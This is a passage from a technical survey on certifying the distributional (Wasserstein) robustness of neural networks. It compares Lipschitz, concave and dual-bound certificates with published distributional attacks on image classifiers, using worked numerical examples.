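For any number of classes, the gradient with respect to the logits is the softmax vector minus a fixed vector, so it has the same Lipschitz constant as softmax. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that this constant is ½ in every p-norm, where many earlier papers had used 1. If sᵢ is the probability of class i, the matrix of partial derivatives has sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on the diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere, so the absolute values in row i add up to 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). This sum is at most ½, and it falls to about 0.02 when sᵢ is 0.99. The columns have the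 same sums, so the bound of ½ holds in both the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, and an interpolation inequality extends it to the p-norms in between.

The constant ½ gives a tighter bound than √2 when the logits move a small distance. If the gradient has Euclidean length g at the current logits, moving them by a distance d raises cross-entropy by at most gd + d²/4. At 99% confidence with two classes, g is 0.014, so a movement of 0.5 raises the loss by at most 0.070. The bound from √2 is 0.71, and the true maximum increase is 0.010.

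This protection disappears when the budget limits only the average distance that points move. Take a logistic regression whose weight vector has dual norm 5, with every data point on the correct side at 99% confidence, so that m is 4.6. If an adversary may move each point by at most 0.2, m falls by at most 1 and the loss rises by at most 0.017. The Lipschitz certificate gives a bound of 5 × 0.2 = 1, about 59 times as much. If 0.2 is instead the average distance, moving a tenth of the probability mass by 2 raises the average loss by 0.54, moving a hundredth by 20 raises it by 0.95, and moving a thousandth by 200 raises it by 0.995. These points end up deep on the wrong side of the boundary, where the slope is close to its maximum of 5.

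The certificate is exact here no matter how confident the model is, as it is for every convex loss on unbounded data. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) proves the logistic case directly, though the printed lemma has a sign error, with −∞ in place of +∞.

### Capping the certificate

A loss with a maximum M can't have an average above M under any distribution. Any valid certificate therefore stays valid after capping:

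$$R_p(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \min\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x_i)+L\varepsilon,\ M\Big).$$

M has to be a proven maximum, since the largest loss in the data may not be the largest possible. For the misclassification loss, M is 1. Cross-entropy has no maximum in general, but it has one if the logits are bounded, for instance because the last hidden layer uses sigmoids. With ten classes and all logits between −5 and 5, cross-entropy can't exceed 12.2, which is a loose bound for a network with an average loss of 0.3.

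In the one-input network from the first section, with its data point at −2, the loss never exceeds 0.974. The Lipschitz certificate reaches that value at a budget of 0.80, so the cap applies at larger budgets. The capped certificate is exact for budgets of 3 or more. At a budget of 1, it gives 0.974 while the true worst-case risk is 0.641, because the cap does not account for how far the adversary must go to reach the maximum loss.

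### Growth functions and the concave certificate

The growth function of a data point xᵢ records that distance. It is the largest rise in loss reachable within distance t:

$$\Delta_i(t)=\sup\{\ell(z)-\ell(x_i):\ \|z-x_i\|\le t\}.$$

For the one-input network, it is zero up to t = 2, rises to 0.5 at t = 3 and then stays there. For a logistic regression that gives a point's true class probability p, it is log(p + (1 − p)e^{‖w‖t}), where ‖w‖ is the dual norm of the weights. The slope of this curve starts at (1 − p)‖w‖ and rises towards ‖w‖ as t grows.

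An adversary with an average budget can split a data point between two destinations, and so reach any point on a straight line between two points of the growth function's graph. The relevant curve is therefore the least concave majorant, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the growth function. For the one-input network, the majorant rises in a straight line from the origin to 0.5 at t = 3 and is flat afterwards. For logistic regression, it is the line ‖w‖t, because the growth function curves upwards and its slope approaches ‖w‖. The majorant lies above the flat stretch near a confident prediction.

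Chu turns this picture into a theorem. Let Δ_max(t) be the largest of the Δᵢ(t), and let C be its least concave majorant. For p = 1,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \sup_{t\ge\varepsilon}\frac{\varepsilon}{t}\,\Delta_i(t)\ \le\ R_1(\varepsilon)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x_i)\ \le\ C(\varepsilon).$$

The upper bound, the concave certificate, has a short proof:

1. Take a plan that carries the data to some distribution Q over an average distance of at most ε.
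2. Probability that travels a distance t raises the loss by at most Δ_max(t), and therefore by at most C(t).
3. The average of a concave function is at most its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so the average rise is at most C at the average distance.
4. C never decreases, so this is at most C(ε).

For the lower bound, the adversary picks a distance t ≥ ε for each data point, moves a share ε/t of its probability to the best destination within t, and leaves the rest in place. The point's probability moves an average distance of at most ε, and the adversary gains (ε/t)Δᵢ(t). Choosing the best t for each point gives the sum on the left.

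The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz, and a version of it holds for every order p. When L is finite, C starts with slope S, the slope from the data, and its slope decreases towards κ, the slope at infinity. C is therefore never above Sε or Lε. Chu also shows that, for finite p, the two bounds are either both finite at every budget or both infinite at every budget.

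### When the two bounds meet

No term in the lower bound can exceed C(ε), so the two bounds are equal if and only if every data point can reach C(ε) with its own budget of ε. Convex losses on unbounded space meet this condition at every budget, since Δᵢ(t)/t tends to L from every starting point. The condition also holds if all data points share one concave growth function.

If they share a growth function that isn't concave, the upper bound is still exact but the lower bound can fall short. Suppose there is one data point, and the loss is 0 at distances below 1 from it, 1 at distances from 1 up to 3, and 1.8 from distance 3 on. With a budget of 2, the best plan sends half of the probability to distance 1 and half to distance 3, which raises the loss by 1.4, equal to C(2). The lower bound gives only 1.2, because its adversary can move probability to just one destination and must leave the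 rest at the data point.

By the dual formula, the worst-case rise is the smallest value, over all multipliers λ, of λε plus the average net gain of the data points. Replacing the average net gain with the largest one gives the upper bound C(ε). In these cases, all data points have the same growth function, so the average and largest net gains are equal and the bound is exact.

Otherwise the concave certificate can exceed the true rise. Suppose half of the data is at 0 and half at 2, with the kinked loss of Le and colleagues. From 0, the growth function is t up to t = 1 and (t + 1)/2 beyond. From 2, it is t/2. The first is never below the second and is already concave, so C equals the growth function from 0. At a budget of 5, the true rise is 2.75, the concave certificate is 3 and the Lipschitz certificate is 5. The concave certificate is too high because it treats the half at 2 as if it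 were also at 0, where the first unit of movement raises the loss twice as much. The lower bound is the average of 3 and 2.5, which equals the true rise. But at budgets up to ε = ½, the concave certificate is exact at ε, while the lower bound reaches only ¾ε because it gives every point the same budget.

Taking the maximum over data points can loosen the bound much more than this. Suppose the loss is the misclassification loss and 100 points are correctly classified, one of them 0.1 from the decision boundary and the other 99 at a distance of 10. An average budget of 0.1 allows 10 units of movement in total. Moving the nearest point across the boundary uses 0.1 units, and the remaining 9.9 move 99% of the mass of one more point across, so the worst-case error rate is 1.99%. The concave certificate gives 100%, about 50 times too large, because the growth function of the nearest point alone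 jumps to 1 at a distance of 0.1.

Averaging the concave majorants of the individual points doesn't solve the problem. For the kinked loss at a budget of ½, that average is 0.375, below the true rise of 0.5, because the adversary doesn't have to give each point the same budget. The exact value is the best division:

$$R_1(\varepsilon)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x_i)=\sup\Big\{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N C_i(\varepsilon_i):\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\varepsilon_i\le\varepsilon\Big\},$$

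where Cᵢ is the least concave majorant of Δᵢ. This is the dual formula in another form, and anyone who knows all the growth functions can compute it. For a neural network, nobody does, because finding Δᵢ(t) means maximising a non-convex loss over a ball.

### Adversarial scores

Chu's practical substitute works layer by layer. An adversarial score of a function f is a non-decreasing concave function F with

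$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le F(\|x'-x\|)\quad\text{for every pair of inputs.}$$

For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the line F(t) = Lt is always a valid score, and a function that levels off also has a lower one. If two inputs are a distance t apart, the first layer's outputs are at most F₁(t) apart, and the second layer's outputs are at most F₂(F₁(t)) apart. This composition is also non-decreasing and concave, so it is a score for both layers together. If the last function is the loss and labels stay fixed, the composed score at ε bounds the rise in worst-case risk.

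If the input to a layer of sigmoids changes by at most t in the max norm, meaning no unit's input changes by more than t, the output changes by at most tanh(t/4) in the same norm. This is because the sigmoid is steepest at zero and symmetric around it, so its output changes most when the input goes from −t/2 to t/2. At t = 8, this bound is 0.96, while the Lipschitz bound t/4 is 2, twice the width of the sigmoid's output range. At t = 1, the bounds are 0.245 and 0.25, so the tanh bound is only slightly tighter for small changes.

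The table compares scores with Lipschitz bounds. For the two losses, t is the change in the prediction error e.

| Layer or loss | Norm | Score | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Wx + b | any p-norm | ‖W‖t | ‖W‖t |
| ReLU | any p-norm | t | t |
| Sigmoid | largest change | tanh(t/4) | t/4 |
| Sigmoid, n units | Euclidean | √n·tanh(t/(4√n)) | t/4 |
| Tanh | largest change | 2·tanh(t/2) | t |
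| Softmax | largest change | tanh(t/2) | t/2 |
| Normalisation, x/√(‖x‖² + c) | Euclidean | t/√(t²/4 + c) | t/√c |
| Squared loss e²/2, cut off at c²/2 | absolute value | ct − t²/2 up to t = c, then c²/2 | ct |
| Square-root loss, √\|e\| | absolute value | √t | none |

The normalising layer has the largest gap between the Lipschitz bound and the actual change in output. With c = 0.01, its Lipschitz constant is 10, but no two outputs can be more than 2 apart. For inputs a distance of 1 apart, the outputs differ by at most 1.96, while the Lipschitz bound is 10.

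The entry for softmax differs from Chu's, which gives softmax the same score as the sigmoid and is too small. With two classes, moving the logits from (−½, ½) to (½, −½) changes each by 1 and raises the first probability from 0.269 to 0.731. That is a rise of 0.46, but the sigmoid's score allows only tanh(¼) ≈ 0.245. If each logit changes by at most t, the log-odds of any class change by at most 2t, so its probability changes by at most tanh(t/2), which is the correct score. Its slope at zero is ½, in agreement with Nair. Chu also lists log-softmax among the functions with constant 1. For Euclidean distance, cross-entropy alone has constant √2 in the logits, so a certificate built on that entry would be invalid too.

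For a network of two weight matrices with norms 8 and 4, each followed by sigmoids, the composed score in the largest-change norm is tanh(tanh(2t)) for an input change of size t, and the layer-product bound is 2t. At t = 1, the composed score is 0.75 and the layer-product bound is 2. At t = 0.1, they are 0.195 and 0.2.

Scores have some clear limits:

- In a ReLU network with linear layers, every score is a straight line, so the composed score is just the layer-product bound times t, with the whole error from multiplying layers.
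- If the layers before a sigmoid have a large product, the score shoots up to its ceiling almost at once. With a product of 1,000, it is already 0.987 at a distance of 0.01, and beyond that it is little more than a cap.
- In the Euclidean norm, wide layers saturate late because the adversary can spread the movement over many units. With 100 sigmoids, the score at t = 8 is 1.97, against a Lipschitz bound of 2.
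- The definition covers every pair of inputs, so the score no longer depends on where the data are. For the kinked loss with all data at 2 and a budget of 5, the concave certificate gives the exact rise of 2.5. The best adversarial score gives 3, because some other starting point allows it.

### Travel times in Madrid and handwritten digits

Chu tests the score on a regression task that uses 1,000 random nodes of the Madrid road network. A neural network with two layers of 16 tanh units predicts the shortest travel time to the city centre from a node's coordinates, and the loss is the absolute error. For budgets from 0 to 0.001, the score stays below the Lipschitz certificate, and its curve bends as the tanh units saturate. During training, both grow as the training loss falls, and at a budget of 0.001 the score is much smaller than the certificate. The comparison also includes gradient-based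 approximations, which are not upper bounds.

A score built this way can't exceed the layer-product certificate, so the experiment only shows how large the difference is. Chu doesn't compute the true worst-case risk or run an attack, so we don't know how tight the score is. The task also lets the adversary change labels, using 0.0001 of the budget per unit of travel time. The adversary can therefore always raise the loss by 10,000 per unit of budget through the labels alone, or by 10 at the largest budget. As a result, the score keeps rising at least that fast after every tanh unit has saturated.

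The classification experiment concerns generalisation, the gap between accuracy on training and test images. The theory behind it uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Chu bounds how much this complexity changes when training uses worst-case losses within distance ε. The bound is the average growth function at ε for the worst model in the class, with no separate factor for width or depth.

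For the test, Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with gradient-based attacks in the 1-norm, the Euclidean norm and the largest-change norm, with ten runs per budget. One version compared images of 14 × 14, 28 × 28 and 56 × 56 pixels at budgets from 0 to 0.10 in steps of 0.02. A revised version also varied the width and used depths of 2, 4 and 6. Wider and deeper networks did not have dramatically larger accuracy gaps, and the smallest images had a larger gap than the largest ones. These results are consistent with a bound without explicit factors for width and depth, though a growth function can itself become steeper with more layers. They provide little evidence about the concave certificate, because a gap in accuracy isn't a worst-case risk.

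Chu also uses the concave certificate to bound the loss on the true distribution, with a budget of order $N^{-1/n}$ for N samples in n dimensions. In an example with a billion samples and the dimensions of GPT-3, a large language model, $N^{-1/n}$ is 0.998. The formula leaves out width and depth, but it has a serious drawback, since more data hardly reduce the budget in such a space.

### Measuring the curve from data

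*Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) also replaces the constant with a curve, but measures it from input-output pairs instead of deriving it from the weights. The modulus of continuity ω(t) is the largest change in output between any two inputs at most t apart. An adversarial score is a concave upper bound on ω, and the global Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ω(t)/t. For tanh on the interval from −100 to 100, ω(10) is just under 2, while the Lipschitz bound is 10. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has no finite Lipschitz constant, but its ω(t) is √t.

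The discrete modulus of continuity considers only pairs of points in a data set. It can be computed in one pass over all pairs, without access to the network's weights. For classifiers, the discrete modulus of the labels provides a baseline. If each label is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, two different labels are √2 apart, so this modulus is zero below the smallest distance between two points of different classes and √2 from there on. A network that reproduces the labels exactly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least √2 divided by that distance. On the Iris and MNIST data, the discrete moduli of well-trained networks followed this step closely, while those of untrained networks did not.

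A curve measured this way is a lower bound. Every pair of data points is also a pair of inputs, so the discrete modulus can't exceed the true one, but it misses anything steep between or beyond the data. The score x + 19·ReLU(x − 10) from the previous section has slope 1 at every data point below 10, so data from that range give a constant of 1 instead of 20. With an affine model of California house prices, where the slope is the same everywhere, the data gave 1.11 and the exact constant was 1.12. For ReLU networks on the same data, Dölz and colleagues compare the steepest slope between data points with the layer product and with ECLipsE, a fast semidefinite method meant to produce upper bounds:

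| Layers and width | Layer product | ECLipsE | Steepest slope in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 50 | 134 | 4.10 | 5.22 |
| 3 layers of 200 | 1,010 | 4.45 | 5.60 |
| 5 layers of 50 | 1,530 | 2.05 | 1.81 |
| 5 layers of 200 | 38,800 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 20 layers of 50 | 1.04 × 10¹² | 0.057 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The slope between any two data points is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In three of these rows, such a slope exceeds the ECLipsE value, so that value can't be a valid upper bound. Dölz and colleagues note the underestimates and report that all the runs used the faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast. The 20-layer network had failed to learn and returned almost the same output for every house, yet its layer product is a trillion.

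Turning the measurement into a guarantee requires a bound on how far it can fall below the true modulus. Dölz and colleagues prove that if every point of the region is within r/2 of a data point, the true modulus exceeds the discrete one by at most 3ω(r). This correction contains the true modulus, so computing it requires a valid bound from another source. With the layer product of 134 for the smallest network and r = 0.2, the correction is 80, far more than the slopes of about 5 found in the data. This coverage condition is also hard to meet. The housing data have eight inputs, and covering an eight-dimensional unit cube to within 0.1 takes at least 24 million points, but the data set has about 20,000.

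For large data sets, Dölz and colleagues compare only pairs within random batches, which lowers the result further. On MNIST, batches of 10 gave a constant of 0.179 for a trained network, while comparing all 70,000 images gave 0.242. For AlexNet on about 1.5 million ImageNet images, the estimate rose from 0.0077 with batches of 10 to 0.0106 with batches of 100 and stayed there with batches of 1,000. This plateau is weak evidence of convergence, since the MNIST estimate also stayed at 0.197 from one batch size to the next before rising again.

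## Average budgets and per-input budgets

The Lipschitz certificate bounds the increase in loss by Lε whether the budget ε limits the average distance or each input separately. A per-input budget is more restrictive than an average one, so the certificate can look far too large next to a per-input attack. This difference in budgets can explain anywhere from a small part of the gap between a certificate and an attack to almost all of it.

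### Why one bound covers every order

Suppose a transport plan moves probability over various distances t. By Jensen's inequality, the quantity (average of $t^p$)$^{1/p}$ never falls as p grows, and it never exceeds the largest distance. The sets of allowed distributions are therefore nested:

$$\{Q:W_\infty(Q,P_N)\le\varepsilon\}\ \subseteq\ \{Q:W_2(Q,P_N)\le\varepsilon\}\ \subseteq\ \{Q:W_1(Q,P_N)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

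These sets differ most in how far they let a small share of the data move. An adversary that moves a share $s$ of the probability and leaves the rest in place can move that share by up to $\varepsilon/s^{1/p}$. For example, 1% of the data can move by $100\varepsilon$ at $p = 1$, by $10\varepsilon$ at $p = 2$ and by $\varepsilon$ at $p = \infty$.

A larger set can only raise the worst-case risk, so $R_1(\varepsilon)\ge R_2(\varepsilon)\ge R_\infty(\varepsilon)$. Chu shows that the upper and lower bounds built from growth functions follow the same order. The Lipschitz certificate bounds $R_1(\varepsilon)$ and therefore all three risks. Even at p = ∞, no multiple of ε smaller than Lε bounds the increase in risk for every loss with Lipschitz constant L, because moving every point by ε can raise a linear loss by Lε.

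For other convex losses, the certificate is exact at p = 1 but can be very loose at larger p. In the earlier example of a confident logistic regression with a budget of 0.2, the worst-case increase in loss was 1 at p = 1, which equals the certificate, but only 0.017 at p = ∞. At p = 2, the attacker's best plan moves about 1.2% of the probability a distance of 1.82, which raises the loss by 0.054. Almost all of the gap between the certificate and the per-input worst case comes from replacing the average budget with a per-input budget.

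Whether the worst-case risk is finite can depend on the order p. Chu considers a linear model whose loss is the absolute error raised to a power α. At any positive budget, the worst-case risk is infinite if p < α and finite if p ≥ α. For squared error (α = 2), it is therefore infinite at p = 1, as in the earlier example of x², but finite at p = 2. With a single data point whose error is 1, a weight vector of dual norm 1 and a budget of 0.1, the worst-case risk exceeds the original risk by 1.1² − 1 = 0.21 at both p = 2 and p = ∞.

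### A tent-shaped loss at three orders

Consider a ReLU network with one input x and two classes, where the logit of the true class is always 0. The other logit is 0 up to x = 5, climbs with slope 10 to a peak of 10 at x = 6, and falls back to 0 at x = 7. Cross-entropy rises by 9.307, from log 2 = 0.693 where both logits are 0 to 10.000 at the peak, and its Lipschitz constant with respect to x is 10 to three decimals. All the data are at x = 0, and the budget is 1.

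At p = 1, the adversary can move a sixth of the probability to the peak, which raises the average loss by 9.307/6, or about 1.55.

At p = 2, the squared budget is 1, and moving a share s of the probability a distance of 6 uses 36s of it. The adversary can therefore move only 1/36 of the probability to the peak, which raises the average loss by 9.307/36 = 0.259. No other plan does better, because the loss increase divided by the squared distance is zero up to x = 5, rises to 0.259 at x = 6 and then falls. Under any plan, the average loss therefore rises by at most 0.259 times the average squared distance, which is at most 1.

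At p = ∞, every bit of probability stays between −1 and 1, where the loss is constant, so the rise is zero.

| Order | The budget limits | Best plan | True rise | Certificate's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | average distance | 1/6 of the probability to x = 6 | 1.55 | 10 |
| p = 2 | root mean square distance | 1/36 of the probability to x = 6 | 0.26 | 10 |
| p = ∞ | largest distance | none raises the loss | 0 | 10 |

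The gap between the certificate and a per-input attack is 10. Only 1.55 of it comes from the difference between average and per-input budgets. The other 8.45 would remain even if the attacker had the average budget that the certificate assumes, because the steep part of the loss is far from the data.

The comparison also depends on the budget. At p = 1, the certificate is 6.4 times too large for every budget up to 6. At p = 2, the true rise is proportional to ε², so the certificate becomes looser relative to the true rise as the budget shrinks. At ε = 0.1, the certificate is 1, while the true rise is 0.0026. At p = ∞, the true rise is zero until the budget exceeds 5. At a budget of 6, the adversary can move all the data to the peak under any of the three orders, so the true rise is 9.3 in each case, while the certificate is 60.

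### The first distributional attacks

In 2023, Bai, He and colleagues pointed out in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that even researchers who motivated their training methods with distributional threats had tested the trained networks with per-input attacks. They built what they believed were the first attacks for the distributional case, mainly at p = 2.

Their method extends projected gradient descent. An ordinary attack in the largest-change norm gives every image the same step size. In their method with p = 2, each image's step size is proportional to the length of the loss gradient at that image, so more of the budget goes to images where the loss is more sensitive to changes. After each step, a projection brings the whole data set back within the root mean square budget. The step sizes come from a first-order formula that estimates the worst-case risk but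 does not bound it.

The choice of loss matters more when images share a budget. An attack on cross-entropy may waste budget on images that the network already misclassifies, because their loss can still be steep. This does no harm under a per-input budget, which can't be transferred to other images. To avoid the waste under a shared budget, Bai and colleagues use a rectified loss that is zero for every misclassified image. For other images, it measures the true class's lead over the runner-up relative to the spread of the top three logits.

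They tested leading networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255 in the largest-change norm, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, which uses per-input budgets. Under the p = 2 attack, it was 45.46% with the rectified loss, 61.32% with cross-entropy and 79.00% with the unrectified version of the new loss. The p = 2 budget allows every perturbation that the per-input budget allows, so the true worst-case accuracy at p = 2 can't be higher than 57.66%. The attacks with cross-entropy and the unrectified loss therefore missed stronger perturbations that the budget allowed. For a Euclidean budget of ½, accuracy was 75.78% under AutoAttack and 61.69% under the p = 2 attack with the rectified loss.

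A follow-up, *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), fine-tunes existing networks against distributional attacks. It extends TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between a network's predictions on original and attacked images. This fine-tuning improved distributional robustness on a range of RobustBench models while preserving their per-input robustness.

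### Splitting an image's weight

The attack of Bai and colleagues moves each image as a whole. An adversary with a finite order p may also move part of an image's probability and leave the rest at the original. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, use this freedom by separating the search for destinations from the allocation of the budget. For classification error, their attack works roughly as follows:

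1. From each correctly classified image, follow gradients towards a few leading rival classes until the prediction changes. Bisect the last step to locate the change more precisely, and keep the nearest misclassified input found.
2. Rank the images by the distance to that input, raised to the power p.
3. Move the cheapest images first, until the budget runs out. The last one usually splits, with part of its weight at the original and part at the misclassified input.

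A simpler variant moves the same share of every image's weight, which wastes budget on images far from the boundary. The ranking avoids this and is optimal if the distances are correct.

In the earlier example, ten points lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 from a decision boundary, and a budget of 0.05 gives a worst-case error rate of 26.7% at p = 1. Raising p with the same budget lowers this rate. At p = 2, the squared budget is 0.0025 per point, or 0.025 in total. Moving the nearest point to the boundary uses 0.01, and moving the second would use 0.04, so the adversary can move the first point and three eighths of the second point's probability mass, for an error rate of 13.75%. At p = ∞, the error rate is zero because no point is within 0.05 of the boundary.

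Le and colleagues measured distance in the largest-change norm and used budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network falls from 93.68% on unmodified test images to 73.71% under AutoAttack and to 32.90% under the average-budget attack. On ImageNet, the accuracy of Swin-L, a large image transformer, falls from 78.62% to 59.68% under AutoAttack and to 17.96% under the average-budget attack.

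A comparison of three smaller networks, all of the ResNet-18 type, includes p = 2. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, that any of the tested attacks reached:

| Data | No attack | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 25.19 | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45 | 27.68 | 4.09 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 52.92 | 25.26 | 2.65 | 0.00 |

The pattern held across a larger set of 18 networks. With the new search method, average accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 networks was 29.52% at p = 2 and 17.97% at p = 1. On the four ImageNet networks, it was 17.71% at p = 2 and 8.84% at p = 1.

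Allocating the budget well matters at p = 2. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Bai and colleagues' attack left an accuracy of 46.71% when it moved whole images. Le and colleagues lowered it to 31.42% by adding more distant and bisected destinations and then choosing the best weights. At p = ∞, choosing the weights changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points. This is expected because an adversary with a per-input budget gains nothing by splitting an image.

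These drops mostly reflect the change in threat model, because the network and its distances to the decision boundary are the same under both attacks. In the first CIFAR-10 example, the average-budget attack makes the network misclassify a further 60.78% of the test images. If it uses its whole budget, those images move by an average of ε/0.6078, or 1.65ε, which is about 13/255. AutoAttack can move each image by at most 8/255, whereas the average-budget attack can leave a very robust image unchanged and use its 8/255 on another image that needs, say, 14/255 to be misclassified.

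Whether the lower figure matters depends on the use. Per-input budgets suit an attacker who must keep every image looking unchanged, and average budgets suit a shift that may affect some inputs strongly. The new search can change every pixel value in an image by up to 4ε. On CIFAR-10, this is an eighth of the range from black to white, which a person could well notice.

These accuracies come from attacks, so they are only upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. At p = 1, the cap on distance can make them too high. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, the new search left 2.03% of images correctly classified, while using destinations from Bai and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to zero.

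### Why accuracy can't measure the certificate's slack

The Lipschitz certificate bounds average loss, but the attack figures above measure accuracy. A fall in accuracy from 93.68% to 32.90% doesn't determine the worst-case cross-entropy, so we can't use it to calculate how loose the certificate is.

The more accurate of two networks can have the higher worst-case loss. Suppose there are ten classes and all the data belong to the first. One network always gives the first class a logit of 0.01 and the others 0, so it classifies every input correctly, with a loss of 2.29. A second network always gives the first class 0, one other class 0.01 and the rest −20, so it misclassifies every input, but its loss is only 0.70. Neither network's output depends on the input, so both Lipschitz constants are zero and both certificates are exact at every budget and order. Robust accuracy is therefore also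 the same as ordinary accuracy, 100% for the first network and zero for the second.

Le and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible for cross-entropy and many other common losses, at every order p and every positive budget. Worst-case loss always ranks classifiers the same way as worst-case error only if the loss is a positive multiple of the misclassification loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. They also found that, of two trained CIFAR-10 networks, the one with higher accuracy under attack also had higher cross-entropy under attack, at p = 1, 2 and ∞.

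A fair test would compare an attack with a certificate for the same quantity and the same kind of budget. Certified radii make this possible for accuracy. No misclassified input can be nearer than the certified radius, so replacing the distances in the ranking with these radii gives a valid upper bound on the error rate. In the ten-point example, suppose each certified radius is half the true distance. The average budget of 0.05 then covers four points instead of two and two thirds, so the bound on the error rate is 40%, while the true rate is 26.7%. The difference of 13.3 percentage points is real slack, since both figures refer to errors under the same average budget.

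## Which bounds are guarantees and which are estimates

A robustness figure is a guarantee only if it can never overstate a network's robustness. Dual bounds are valid under conditions that one can sometimes check. Gradient formulas and sampled constants can overstate robustness without warning. Even a proven bound can fail in practice because of a bug or rounding error.

### Dual bounds

In the dual formula, every price λ on distance gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case risk, and the best price gives the exact value. For the tent-shaped network from the previous section, with all data at 0 and an average budget of 1, the bound on the rise in loss is

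$$\lambda+\max(0,\ 9.307-6\lambda),$$

because the best destination is the peak, which adds 9.307 to the loss at a distance of 6. Setting λ = 10 gives the Lipschitz certificate of 10, and λ = 2 gives 2. The best price is 1.55, which gives the true rise of 1.55. Lower prices make the bound worse again: λ = 1 gives 4.31 and λ = 0 gives 9.31, the most that the loss can rise anywhere.

These bounds are valid only if the maximum inside the formula is correct or too high. Gradient ascent from the data point never moves because the loss is flat there, so at λ = 1 it would find a net gain of 0 instead of 3.31 and return a "bound" of 1, which is below the true rise. An overestimate can give a valid bound without locating the peak. If we can prove only that the loss is constant up to x = 5 and never rises by more than 9.307 after that, the net gain is at most 9.307 − 5λ, and λ = 1.86 gives a valid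 bound of 1.86.

### Making the inner problem concave

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found a setting in which gradient ascent does find the maximum. They mainly use squared Euclidean distance, which corresponds to p = 2:

$$R_2(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \lambda\varepsilon^2+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-x_i\|^2\big].$$

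Their method needs a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient is Lipschitz with some constant H. Along any straight line, the second derivative of such a loss is at most H. Subtracting the penalty λ‖z − x_i‖² lowers it by 2λ, so the expression in brackets is concave when λ is at least H/2. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition as λ ≥ H, which applies when the cost is half the squared distance.) Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a lower peak. If λ is larger than H/2 and the ascent stops where the gradient still has length g, the maximum is at most g²/(2(2λ − H)) above the value reached, and adding that amount keeps the bound valid.

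The non-convex loss 1 + sin x, with one data point at 0, has L and H both equal to 1. At λ = 1, the best destination for the data point is x = 0.450, and the bound on the rise in loss is 0.232 + ε². At a budget of ε = 0.450, the bound is exact: it and the true worst-case rise are both 0.435, while the Lipschitz certificate gives 0.450. At ε = 0.2, the same λ gives a bound of 0.272, but the true worst-case rise is 0.199. Sinha and colleagues prove more generally that, for each λ, the bound is exact at the budget needed to move the data to the best destinations for that λ.

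Larger budgets need a smaller λ, and if λ is too small, concavity is no longer guaranteed. In the example, λ can't go below ½. At λ = ½, the bound is exact for a budget of 0.739, but for a budget of 1.5 it is 1.53, while the true rise is just under 1. The Lipschitz certificate gives a slightly tighter bound of 1.5. The method therefore suits small to moderate budgets, as its inventors say.

The guarantee does not hold for ReLU networks at any budget. Their slope jumps at each kink, so H is infinite and no λ is large enough. For the tent-shaped network at p = 2, with a budget of 1 and λ = 0.2, the expression in brackets has one peak at the data point, with a net gain of 0, and another at x = 6, with a net gain of 2.11. Gradient ascent stays at the data point and returns a bound of 0.2, which is below the true rise of 0.259. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is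 NP-hard for ReLU networks. They recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which follows the curve $e^x-1$ for negative inputs.

A smooth activation makes H finite, but not necessarily small. Bounding H for a deep network means multiplying layer norms, which usually overestimates it, and a large H leaves only tiny budgets. Sinha and colleagues instead check the curvature approximately, by computing second derivatives at each training point. On MNIST, with a convolutional ELU network and a λ of about 0.37, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. The check gives no assurance for the other 2%, and the curvature at an image doesn't limit the curvature further away. The MNIST certificate is therefore a well-supported estimate rather than a guarantee.

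The experiments agree with the theory where it applies. On synthetic data with two input dimensions, the certificate almost equalled the worst-case loss on test data near the budget at which the certificate should be exact. The trained MNIST network had at least 99% ordinary accuracy. It withstood gradient attacks better than networks trained with older methods when the attacks were too small to see, but did worse than those networks at large budgets. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

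The certificate can also cover the unknown true distribution, but only with an extra term for sampling error. Sinha and colleagues leave this term out of their plots and concede that it may be too large for security-critical use. For a fixed test set, the dual bound applies directly to the test images without the extra term. Since the bound covers p = 2, it also covers attacks with the same budget for each image.

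Chu's later concave certificate removes the smoothness condition and needs no bound on H, although computing it exactly for a network still requires a hard maximisation. The certificate also applies to error rates. If the error rate on the data plus the concave certificate for the misclassification loss is at most δ, no distribution within the budget has an error rate above δ. If the error rate on the data plus Chu's lower bound exceeds δ, some distribution within the budget does.

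### First-order gradient formulas

For very small budgets, the gradients at the data points almost determine the worst-case risk. If p is above 1 and 1/p + 1/q = 1, then

$$R_p(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x_i)+\varepsilon\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\nabla\ell(x_i)\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q}+o(\varepsilon),$$

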